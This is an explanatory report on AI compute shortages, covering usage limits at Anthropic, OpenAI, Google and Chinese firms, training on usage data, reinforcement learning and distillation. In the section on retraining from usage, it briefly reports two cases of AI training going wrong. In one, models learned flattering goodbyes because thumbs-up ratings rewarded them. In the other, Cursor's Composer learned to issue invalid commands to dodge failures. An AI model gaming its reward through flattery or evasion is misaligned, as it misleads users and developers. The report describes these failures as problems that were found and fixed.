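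The tenfold rate comes from a 2026 Epoch AI estimate that covers every stage of training. Two of the five rows pass the test, so the calculation can't show whether AI progress is already self-sustaining. Most versions do suggest that a developer's progress would slow if its stock of chips stopped growing.

### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI labour

Tadepalli separates improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability, because a thousand first-year students can't replace one outstanding researcher, however cheap they are. Efficiency is how much AI research a chip supplies on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Tasks are complements in this model, so the ones that only humans can do limit how much the others contribute.

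The next table uses Tadepalli's formula and baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks (0.61). It compares two invented developers with 1,000 human researchers each. One has enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers, and the other has enough for 10,000. Research is scaled to equal 1 when the humans work alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Research with 1,000 AI researchers | Research with 10,000 AI researchers | Lead |
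|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 2.1 times |
| 80% | 2.0 | 9.9 | 5.0 times |
| 90% | 2.0 | 11.0 | 5.5 times |

When AI can do only 26% of the tasks, having ten times as many chips speeds up research very little. Even unlimited chips would raise research only to 2.2, because humans would still have to do the remaining tasks. As AI learns more kinds of task, the larger developer's research lead grows. The smaller developer gains nothing more once AI can do over 50% of the tasks, because it would only be spreading the same chips over more tasks.

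If the smaller developer's AI needed only a tenth of the computing power to run, that developer would also have 10,000 AI researchers and would catch up completely. Efficiency can therefore make up for missing chips, unlike capability, which makes chips more valuable to whoever has them.

Tadepalli then asks whether efficiency and capability each improve fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires both to have a return above 1. Efficiency has a return of 1.07, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI labour about 2.1 times as efficient, and capability has a return of 3.45. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. The 49% depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, so it isn't a forecast.

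The capability figure looks too high compared with Anthropic's data. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes half the time. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, and in the model each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. AI should therefore have taken over about 70% of the remaining work between February and August 2026. At Anthropic, the share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26%. The same formula applied to that rise gives a capability return of about 0.8, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. The comparison isn't exact, since leading a task is harder than completing it half the time.

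The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which is the only reason its smaller developer can catch up through efficiency alone. Efficiency helps much less in Greenblatt's formula. If each AI researcher needs one chip and the smaller developer then halves that requirement, its rival's lead falls from 8.5 times to 6.3 times, because the smaller developer's experiments still need as many chips as before.

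### A wider lead or a milder shortage

AI so far mostly assists human researchers. Globaia reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. For now, the larger developer's extra AI researchers probably add only modestly to its lead, and its chips for experiments matter more. The lead should widen as AI takes on more of the work, and AI's research judgement is already improving. In Anthropic's comparison of AI and human research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

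Better algorithms make a chip shortage less limiting if they spread. The estimate that running AI gets 3.2 times cheaper each year comes from open models, which a developer short of chips can download. Rivals with more chips can use the same models, but the developer can still do more research each year with the chips it has. It is harder for a developer to benefit from a rival's capabilities when the rival keeps its best model for its own staff.

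A developer short of chips can also use AI systems to find ways to get more from the chips it has. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, and one of their examples is making models cheaper to run. Testing whether code runs faster needs few chips and gives a clear answer. But some of these savings soon reach a limit. If software already gets half of a chip's theoretical speed, perfect software could only double that speed. And if a job has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one, it can at most halve the job's cost.

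## Service records: how developers ration users when capacity runs out

A developer without enough chips for its users can turn requests away, limit how much each customer uses, close a product, raise prices or let the service fail. Together, American and Chinese companies have done all five since 2024. How soon a developer runs short depends more on what its users do than on how many it has. Someone using an AI agent, a system that works through long tasks by itself, can need hundreds of times as much compute as someone who chats.

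### How many people one chip can serve

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second Nvidia's GB200 chips, in racks of 72, can write when running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion weights.

The chips first process the user's whole input at once, at a speed limited by how fast they do arithmetic. They then write the answer one token at a time. This step depends more on memory speed, because the chips must fetch the model's weights again for each token. One fetch can serve many users, so a rack runs more efficiently when it handles many requests together. By Epoch AI's idealised figures, a rack takes only about 1.4 times as long to answer 870 ordinary requests together as to answer 100. Beyond 870, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and extra users only slow each other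 down.

Long inputs use much more chip capacity. The chips store data about everything in the conversation and read it again for each new token, and some of the arithmetic grows with the square of the conversation's length.

Epoch AI checked its formula against 111 test runs and found that real chips reached about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory speed. With that correction, a rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second, or 5,600 per chip, when each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The rate falls to about 30% of this level with 25,000 input tokens, a typical length for programming agents, and to 2.5% with 128,000.

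The table shows how many people one GB200 could support at these rates if the chip is busy 55% of the time, Corvino's figure for chips that serve users in China. The chat user is hypothetical. Epoch AI worked out the Meta figure from a report that the company's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and the Apple figure from a report that some engineers may spend up to $300 a day.

| User | Tokens written per day | People per chip |
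|---|---|---|
| Chat user who makes ten ordinary requests | 10,000 | about 26,000 |
| Average Meta employee | 1 million | about 80 |
| Apple engineer who spends the whole $300 | 25 million | about 3 |

For the Meta employee's workload, a chip produces 5,600 tokens a second × 30% × 86,400 seconds × 55%, or about 80 million tokens a day. The average Meta employee therefore needs as much chip capacity as about 330 chat users, because they use 100 times as many tokens and each token takes about 3.3 times as much chip time. A developer can run out of chips without gaining any users if its existing customers start using agents.

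A leading American developer would probably serve fewer people per chip than this. Larger models take more compute to run, and Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6.

### Supply and demand for tokens

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second for ordinary requests, 6 billion for typical programming agents or 500 million for the longest requests. It expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

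Demand is harder to estimate. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold in a year, as has the total for all providers, by one estimate. Epoch AI estimated how much developers might need, using the world's roughly 30 million software engineers and a survey in which 47% of developers used AI daily. If all the daily users used AI as heavily as Meta's employees or Apple's engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

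The supply of 6 billion for programming agents is between 1.5 and 30 times that demand. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio shrinks by a factor of nearly three each year, and the spare capacity would run out between five months and three years after the end of 2025. With the longest requests, the higher estimate of demand is already eight times the supply.

The tenfold growth is weaker evidence of a coming shortage than it looks, because it counts tokens that providers were able to process. Chip capacity grew only 3.4-fold over the same period, so providers must have used smaller models, better software or chips that had been idle. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know how large the models were. Replacing large models with smaller ones reduces demand for chips, but cheaper tokens also encourage new uses, which increases it.

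Some of the demand is also waste. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* describes a craze in Silicon Valley for "tokenmaxxing", in which technology workers compete to use the most tokens. This use would probably disappear if tokens cost more. On the supply side, Epoch AI's total leaves out 60% of the world's computing power, but it also assumes that nobody uses the chips it counts for research or training.

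### Limits and closures in the United States

Chatbot subscribers usually pay a fixed monthly price. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Heim explains that this works for email because a heavy user costs hardly more than a light one. With AI, someone who uses ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much. By Epoch AI's figures, $20 at Kimi K2.6's prices buys about 1.7 million output tokens and the input that goes with them, which would last the average Meta employee less than two days. At the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the same $20 would last a third of a day.

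Heim thinks developers currently prefer limits to higher prices, so that everybody gets some use. Anthropic began by encouraging people to work at quieter times. From 13 to 28 March 2026, it doubled subscribers' five-hour allowances outside the busiest weekday hours (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). Moving work away from the peak lets the same chips serve more people, because capacity left unused at night can't be saved for later.

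On 26 March the company also tightened usage limits during busy hours. The engineer Thariq Shihipar announced on X that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, "to manage growing demand for Claude", as TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) reports. Weekly allowances stayed the same. Shihipar expected about 7% of users to hit a limit they would otherwise have avoided. In the top tier only about 2% would notice a difference, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

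Unplanned outages also limited use of the service. Alderson, a blogger, reproduces a status page from that spring on which Anthropic reported that its main website had worked 98.92% of the time over 30 days, which leaves about eight hours of disruption. The Information blames the outages on server capacity that failed to keep up with demand. According to Fortune (2026), some users suspected that Anthropic was also quietly making its models worse to save compute, which a spokesperson denied.

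Anthropic relaxed its usage limits when it got more chips, which is good evidence that it had been short of them. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that Anthropic would take over the whole capacity of a SpaceX data centre, with more than 220,000 GPUs. If each counts as one H100, that is nearly a fifth of Anthropic's estimated stock at the end of 2025. The same day, the company doubled the five-hour allowances for its coding tool and stopped reducing them at peak hours for individual subscribers.

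On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, its video generator. A spokesperson mentioned growing demand for compute in a statement included in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the app's last day and 24 September as the end of access for other companies' software. The closure also ended a deal in which Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

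A chip shortage was probably not the only reason OpenAI closed Sora, and it might have done so even with plenty of chips. Axios notes that Sora's downloads had fallen 45% by January, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a report that OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable investments.

Google cut free use first. In November 2025, soon after releasing Gemini 3 Pro, it replaced a guarantee of five free prompts a day with "basic access" and cut free images from three a day to two, according to Engadget's *Google limits free Nano Banana Pro image generation usage*. A reply on Google's developer forum, *Is Gemini-2.5-pro disabled for free-tier?*, says the company had also reduced free access to an older model because it "needed to move capacity" to the new ones.

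By June 2026, Google had reportedly limited the use of Gemini by Meta, one of the richest companies in the world. Dent (2026), in *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots*, reports that Google did not have enough capacity to give Meta all it wanted. Curry (2026), in *Google Limits Meta's Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges*, reports that this delayed some of Meta's projects. Meta has about a million H100 equivalents of its own, so a shortage at one developer can delay work even at another that has far more chips than most.

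### Price rises in disguise

A developer can in effect raise its prices by giving subscribers less use for the same monthly fee. TechRadar's *'I'm already down 25% in seven minutes!'* reports that a change OpenAI made for GPT-6.2 lets subscribers use up their allowance up to 40% faster. At the full 40%, a subscriber gets 29% less use for the same money, which is equivalent to a 40% price rise. OpenAI has also reopened its $200 monthly plan to new subscribers with a lower allowance than before, and added a $500 monthly plan, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

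TechRadar's *'It is unacceptable'* reports that the usage allowance on Google's most expensive subscriptions fell by about 40% on 1 December 2026, equivalent to a 67% rise in the price per unit of use. The article attributes the drop to several changes, including background safety checks that count towards the allowance, so a chip shortage may explain only part of it.

Developers sometimes limit usage because serving users costs too much, even when chips are available. TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became 'unsustainably high'* reports that Musk cut allowances for the AI agent Grok Bot because serving it cost too much "relative to revenue". To a user, this looks the same as a limit caused by a chip shortage.

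### Queues and quotas in China

Chinese companies were rationing AI nearly two years before Anthropic's peak-hour limits. *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024) summarises a June 2024 report by The Information that attributed the rationing to a shortage of chips. The livestreaming company Kuaishou limited how many people could test its video generator, Kling. The start-up Moonshot AI, which later made Kimi K2.6, warned users of its chatbot that it might not have enough computing power at peak hours. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance told corporate customers with heavy workloads to wait in line.

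Four of the five did not respond to requests for comment, and ByteDance declined to discuss "market rumors". But the previous November, Alibaba had blamed the export controls when it abandoned a plan to spin off its cloud business.

DeepSeek limited use of its free chatbot in November 2026. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that some people reached a daily limit after less than two hours and received a notice that the servers were busy. The company also cut the maximum input length to about 40,000 characters and stopped supporting long conversations that had been inactive for a week. It made no general announcement, so these details come from users and the notices they received.

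An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek may have to choose among training models, serving businesses that pay for access, and offering free chat. DeepSeek loses little revenue at first by limiting free chat, because it has no paid plan for consumers, although one frustrated user wanted to pay. One of its models was also the most heavily used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. A shortage at DeepSeek can therefore get worse as more people use its models.

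### What a usage limit proves

A developer that limits use for lack of capacity faces more demand than it is willing to supply at the current price, but it doesn't necessarily have fewer chips than its rivals. Anthropic and Google both rationed customers in 2026 with over a million H100 equivalents each, and demand for Anthropic's models was growing very quickly. A less popular developer with a tenth of the chips might need no limits. Rationing in China is therefore weak evidence that the export controls are working, unless it is more severe than rationing in America, which nobody has measured.

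A developer that limits usage may still have chips it could give to users. Heim cites reports that AI companies use about 60% of their compute for research and development. A company that moved a sixth of that compute to its users would increase its serving capacity by a quarter. A company that limits users instead has decided that the research is worth more, or that the chips are unsuited to serving.

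Bad forecasts can also cause rationing. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but its commitments to buy compute are fixed, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would rather lose some customers temporarily than bankrupt the company by overestimating demand. In an internal memo, the revenue chief of OpenAI, a competitor with reason to criticize Anthropic, called this caution a "strategic misstep."

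In Heim's account of a chip shortage, a developer might serve one million users instead of ten million. The records mostly show a milder response, with developers keeping their users but giving the heaviest ones less. If all of Shihipar's 7% of users had cancelled, Anthropic could have lost more than 7% of its revenue, since heavy users tend to buy expensive plans. But the estimate also included people who pay nothing. Nobody can count the people who heard about the limits and never signed up.

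### Did users go to rivals?

Tech Brew reports that frequent downtime pushed some of Anthropic's business customers to competitors, and Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) describes OpenAI courting developers who were fed up with Anthropic's limits and outages. Neither article includes a figure for Anthropic's losses. They were small compared with its gains, since its annualised revenue more than tripled between late 2025 and April 2026, when the limits were causing the most complaints.

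Growth slowed in the summer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to the quality of the models, because people disliked several of Anthropic's releases and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The limits may also have had a delayed effect, but revenue figures don't distinguish customers who left because of a model from those who left because of a limit.

A limit at one developer also drives away fewer customers when all the leading developers are short of chips, because people who leave need somewhere better to go. TechRadar mentions users who left ChatGPT Plus over the GPT-6.2 change and moved to Google's Ultra plan shortly before Google made its own 40% cut.

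A developer could measure the loss from rationing by giving randomly chosen subscribers a higher allowance and comparing their cancellation rate with that of other subscribers. Developers control the allowances and see the cancellations, so this would be much easier than assigning chips to research teams at random, and the answer would be valuable to them. They have published no such results.

### Serving more people per chip

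Developers can often answer a request with much less compute. ChatGPT's automatic mode sends easy questions to a model that replies at once and saves longer reasoning for hard ones. OpenAI estimates that in five hours a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra or 350 to 3,000 messages to the small GPT-6 Luna, about 70 times as many.

Caching also helps, especially with agents, which send much of the same text repeatedly. The developer stores the results of processing that text and reuses them for the next request. On one of its price lists, OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for cached input. A request to GPT-6 Astra with 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 7.5 credits without caching and 3 credits if 80% of the input is cached. The same request with the same caching costs less than 0.07 credits on GPT-5.6 Luna. Prices include a profit margin that may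 differ between models, so the saving in chip time could be larger or smaller than the saving in price.

The people-per-chip table ignores caching, so one chip could support more of Meta's employees than it suggests.

These savings don't necessarily end the rationing. On 13 July 2026 OpenAI released the efficient GPT-5.6 Sol more widely and dropped the five-hour limit on Plus subscribers' use of its coding and work tools, but it restored the limit on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the limit would help the company manage its computing resources and that casual users had been accidentally using up their weekly allowance, Android Authority reports. If compute was the main reason, growing demand had used up the savings within six weeks.

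Small models are also poor substitutes where quality matters most. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, developers would reserve their largest models for work such as programming, where customers will pay a high price per token, and move everyday users to smaller ones. A developer short of chips could then keep most of its users, but they would get a worse model than a well-supplied rival could offer. That model might still be better than the one they used a year earlier.

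## Training experiments: how fewer users and chips affect data

When a developer limits how much people use its models, it collects fewer records it can train on that show what users wanted and which answers worked. A shortage also leaves it fewer chips for producing training data without users. Researchers have measured the effect of giving a model less compute for practice, but they have hardly studied the effect of having fewer users.

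### What users leave behind

A program that suggests code gets user feedback on nearly every suggestion. In the setup described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the software logs an acceptance when the programmer presses the Tab key, and a rejection when the programmer makes some other edit or lets ten seconds pass. The program's developer turns each response into a number, called a reward, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-reward behaviour more likely.

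The reward has to discourage bad suggestions without discouraging all of them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the method used at Cursor, the maker of a popular programming tool. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average of −0.15, so the model learns to show nothing when the chance is below 25%.

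Programmers' edits to a model's suggestions contain more information than their decisions to accept or reject them, because edits include the right answer. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected edits from programmers at the Chinese company Tencent. Their software records the cursor's position when the model makes a suggestion, then waits until the programmer moves on. The code then in that spot becomes the training target, whether the programmer accepted, corrected or ignored the suggestion. A second model trims the code to the part the programmer needed at that moment, and further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal information.

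Collecting usage data takes little extra compute, because the developer already has to generate answers for its users. Generating the text without users would also take little compute. At the speed Epoch AI estimates for programming agents running Kimi K2.6, 33 GB200 chips could generate a billion tokens in five hours. Users' judgments of the answers are harder to replace. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer.

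### What retraining on usage has gained

Cursor has retrained its code-suggestion model, Tab, and its programming agent, Composer, on data from live use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process at Meta for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

| Product | Usage data | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's code suggestions | 50,000 samples | Users accept 35.7% of suggestions, up from 25.7% |
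| Cursor Tab | Over 400 million requests a day | 28% higher acceptance rate, with 21% fewer suggestions |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 | Billions of tokens per update | 2.3% more edits kept, 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies |
| Meta's AI characters | Samples from millions of conversations | Seven of eight new versions increased engagement |

Cursor's 28% higher acceptance rate came with 21% fewer suggestions, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but saw fewer bad ones. Tencent's ten-point gain took five months, and the team kept improving how it processed its records during that time, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of having more records. The gain did carry over to programmers outside the company, whose acceptance rate rose from 25% to 37.6%.

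Cursor still trains Composer mainly in simulated programming environments. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, rivals GPT-5.5 at coding for a lower price. Usage data may have contributed only a little to this result, since Cursor also started from an open model instead of training its own from scratch, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

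User ratings are also unreliable. Nie and colleagues found that people often leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model's last message may be only a flattering goodbye. Training directly on thumbs-ups would therefore reward flattery. Meta used paid annotators' preferences as its main reward, and used user reactions only to help select training examples. Even so, one version of its model did unusually well on Meta's automatic scoring but then reduced the company's overall measure of engagement among active users by 2.9%.

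Composer's training went wrong in a similar way. Cursor used to discard examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

Making a model more engaging to talk to doesn't make it better at research. Before the public launch, a version of Meta's model tuned for chat solved 50.5% of a standard set of maths problems, while the model it was based on solved 68%.

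Usage data strengthens a developer's position over time only if the improved model also attracts or keeps users. *SERM* (2026) measured this for a search model trained on a stream of users' queries. Negative feedback fell by 1.2%, but the number of users still active after 14 days rose by only 0.036%, or one extra user for every 2,800 who would have stayed anyway. People may be quicker to switch chatbots than search engines, but a feedback loop this weak would hardly magnify the effects of a chip shortage.

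### Would ten million users beat one million?

None of these experiments varied the number of users, so the central claim about users' value as a source of data remains untested. Dong and colleagues came closest, by training a model on between 30,000 and 200,000 samples. With more samples, the model's suggestions became more similar to the code people wrote. This improvement showed no sign of levelling off, though a few results broke the pattern. The team tested only one programming language because it was short of GPUs.

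Tencent's team had far more records than it could use. Its 10,000 daily users made about 2.7 million requests a day, so 50,000 samples are less than 2% of a day's requests. With a tenth of the users, the team could still have collected that many samples within a day if one request in five was usable. Losing 90% of its users would have harmed this training less than losing the GPUs.

The best argument for having many users is that usage data become outdated. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from recent conversations and one on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Engagement among active users was 10.6% higher with the copy trained on recent prompts. Meta's models of what annotators prefer also quickly became less accurate. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 57.5% of annotators' choices in a December batch, only slightly better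 than chance, compared with 74.2% for a model whose training included December data.

Fresh data matters even more in the method used for Cursor Tab, because the calculation is valid only for suggestions made by the current version of the model. Jackson and colleagues need 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one. In two hours, Tab handles about 33 million requests. A rival with a tenth of the users would need 20 hours to collect as many, so it could update its model about once a day instead of twelve times. That may be often enough, since *AIGQ* (2026) reports that daily updates based on clicks made people click more on search suggestions on the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

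Having more users also exposes a model to rarer problems, which Dong and colleagues consider the main advantage of a widely used product. They predict that a better model will attract more users, who will improve it further, but they did not measure whether the improvement attracted anyone.

Models can replace some of the feedback that users provide. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), a small OpenAI model generated two kinds of comment on maths answers, one in the loose style of ordinary users and one in the style of a professional reviewer. Training with the user-style comments improved accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, and training with the reviewer-style comments improved it by 8.3. Maths is a favourable case, though, because a model can check whether an answer is right without information about what the user wanted.

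Privacy limits how many records a developer can use. Dong and colleagues say that companies must remove anything that identifies users or reveals their employers' private code. Meta filters conversations for personal identifiers before annotators see them or training begins. These limits make the amount of training data depend less on the number of users. If a developer has promised business customers not to train on their work, losing those customers reduces its revenue but not its training data.

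### Practice that runs on chips

In maths and programming, software can grade a model's answers. The model writes, say, sixteen solutions to a problem, and a program compares each answer with the known one or runs the code to see whether it works. If four of the sixteen are right and each earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. The right solutions are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so training makes the reasoning in the right ones more likely. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the solutions and the chip time used to write them is wasted.

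The Chinese developer DeepSeek used this method on a model with 32 billion weights and reported the result in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Each training step used 512 solutions to 32 problems. Over more than 10,000 steps, the model wrote more than five million solutions, each up to 32,768 tokens long.

Developers also have a strong model write finished examples for other models to imitate. DeepSeek used about 5,000 hours of H800 chip time to create the examples for its R1 model, compared with 142,000 hours for the reinforcement learning and other training that produced R1 and its forerunner, R1-Zero. But the chip time needed to create data varies widely. The Olmo 3 team used nearly a thousand times as many hours to make its synthetic data as DeepSeek used for its examples, though on older chips.

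A developer can generate training examples with little compute only if it already has a strong model to write them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, which implies about 2.7 million chip-hours of pretraining. If a chip shortage prevents a developer from training a strong model, the developer also lacks the best source of synthetic data.

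### How much harm less practice does

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of GB200 chip time to measure how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 maths problems. Extra compute let the model repeat these problems more times but did not add new ones. They then tested it on 1,000 problems it had not trained on.

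Progress followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off:

share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent on practice, M is the amount of compute that produces half the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. For the researchers' best training recipe, B was about 2. The table uses that value to show how much a developer loses when it has to cut practice compute.

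| Compute before the cut | Gain before the cut | Gain with half the compute | Gain with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| 3 × M | 90% | 69% | 8% |
| 10 × M | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| 30 × M | 99.9% | 99.6% | 90% |

The same tenfold cut can eliminate nearly all of a developer's gain or only a tenth of it, depending on how much training the developer was doing before. A developer that has trained a small model until it stops improving can lose half its chips with little effect. The lowest figures are the least certain, because the curve leaves out the first 1,500 chip-hours of each run.

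But a well-supplied developer moves to a larger model, which has a higher ceiling. In the same study, Meta's much larger Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Letting the model write longer solutions, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed its progress at first but also raised the ceiling. A shortage can therefore lower a model's ceiling as well as slow its progress towards it. Borrowing can still help, because Meta has published Scout's weights and anyone with enough chips to run the model can start from it.

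Some improvements take almost no compute to copy. In one setup, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% of problems solved to 61%. Finding such improvements takes far more compute. Single experiments took up to 16,000 chip-hours, and the whole study took about four times as many as its largest run. Some methods that looked best in short runs also did worse in long ones. Khatri and colleagues could often avoid being misled by fitting the curve to the first half of a run, which predicted the second half well. A developer short of chips can do the same to abandon weak methods early.

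Reinforcement learning took little compute when DeepSeek caught up with the first reasoning models, but the amount has grown since. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1, its first reasoning model. A developer that had enough chips for this training in early 2025 may not have enough to match its rivals now.

### Copying a stronger model's answers

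Distillation is the main way around a shortage of data and of the chips needed to generate it. A student model learns by copying worked solutions from a stronger teacher model. The teacher learned to write such solutions through millions of attempts, which the student doesn't have to make.

In the best-documented test, from 2025, DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 examples and trained several open models on them. The scores are far below those of current models. The table shows the share of questions that each model from Alibaba's Qwen family answered correctly after this training. AIME is an American maths competition for strong school pupils, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The last two rows are for comparison.

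| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 32 billion | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
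| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | undisclosed | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

A model with 32 billion weights did much better after imitating 800,000 examples from a teacher model than after practising with over five million of its own attempts. It solved 72.6% of the AIME problems after imitation, compared with 47% after practice.

The 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so two or three passes over the examples with the largest Qwen student would take 1,200 to 4,300 H100-hours if the chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed. At $2 an hour, that costs less than $9,000, which even a developer with very few chips can afford.

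The student also needs only the teacher's written answers, which any customer of a model can collect. DeepSeek says it trained the students on R1's answers, although Epoch AI describes the test as using the probabilities that R1 assigned to each possible next token, which would be harder to get from a rival. Developers can also collect such answers by accident. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages it used to train R1's base model, though it says it did not add any on purpose.

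Later evidence is less direct. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as in the R1 test. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation can explain at most part of that reduction, because Olmo 3's developers changed other things too. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini does clearly worse on some tests.

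Based on this evidence, Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. If "several" means four, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would compete as if it had two-fifths as much. Ho calls his estimate a weak guess because the estimated savings range from several-fold on GPQA to several orders of magnitude on a set of easier maths problems.

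Distillation may also make up for a lack of users. If user feedback has improved a teacher model's answers, a student model trained on those answers gets some of the benefit of that feedback.

### What a student still lacks

A student's gains can be very narrow. The smallest student in the R1 test solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on science questions and programming. A developer that judges a distilled model by its maths scores will overestimate how much compute it has saved. Ho also doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

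Copying also makes a developer dependent on its rival. None of the students matched R1 on any of these tests, and a developer can't train a student until the teacher exists. The rival can keep its best model for its own staff or selected customers, and American efforts in 2026 to stop distillation have made copying harder.

Developers with plenty of chips also distil, and from better teacher models. Meta runs a model with 70 billion weights for its AI characters, but it also developed one with 405 billion weights to help write the smaller model's training examples. Meta didn't need a rival's permission to train on the larger model's output, and that model never had to be cheap enough to serve to the public.

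To go further, a student needs practice of its own. DeepSeek gave its students no reinforcement learning and said that adding it could improve them substantially. *Technical Report on Slow Thinking with LLMs* (2025) tried this with the smallest student, whose AIME score rose to 39.3%, compared with the 28.9% that DeepSeek had measured. Practice without a teacher works poorly in small models. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and it saw large gains only from 32 billion weights upwards. (A later attempt with a 7-billion-weight model specialised in maths did better, reaching 22.3%.)

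DeepSeek expected that surpassing the best existing models might still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning. A developer can skip much of the training that its teacher model has already had, but it needs its own chips to train a model to do anything the teacher can't.

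## Company accounts: does revenue decide who can buy chips?

In 2025, investors paid for more than half of what Anthropic and OpenAI spent. By 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered its running costs, including compute, and the company had enough in reserve to pay its bills for the next two years. A developer's chip purchases therefore depend less on what it earned last year than on what investors and suppliers expect it to earn later.

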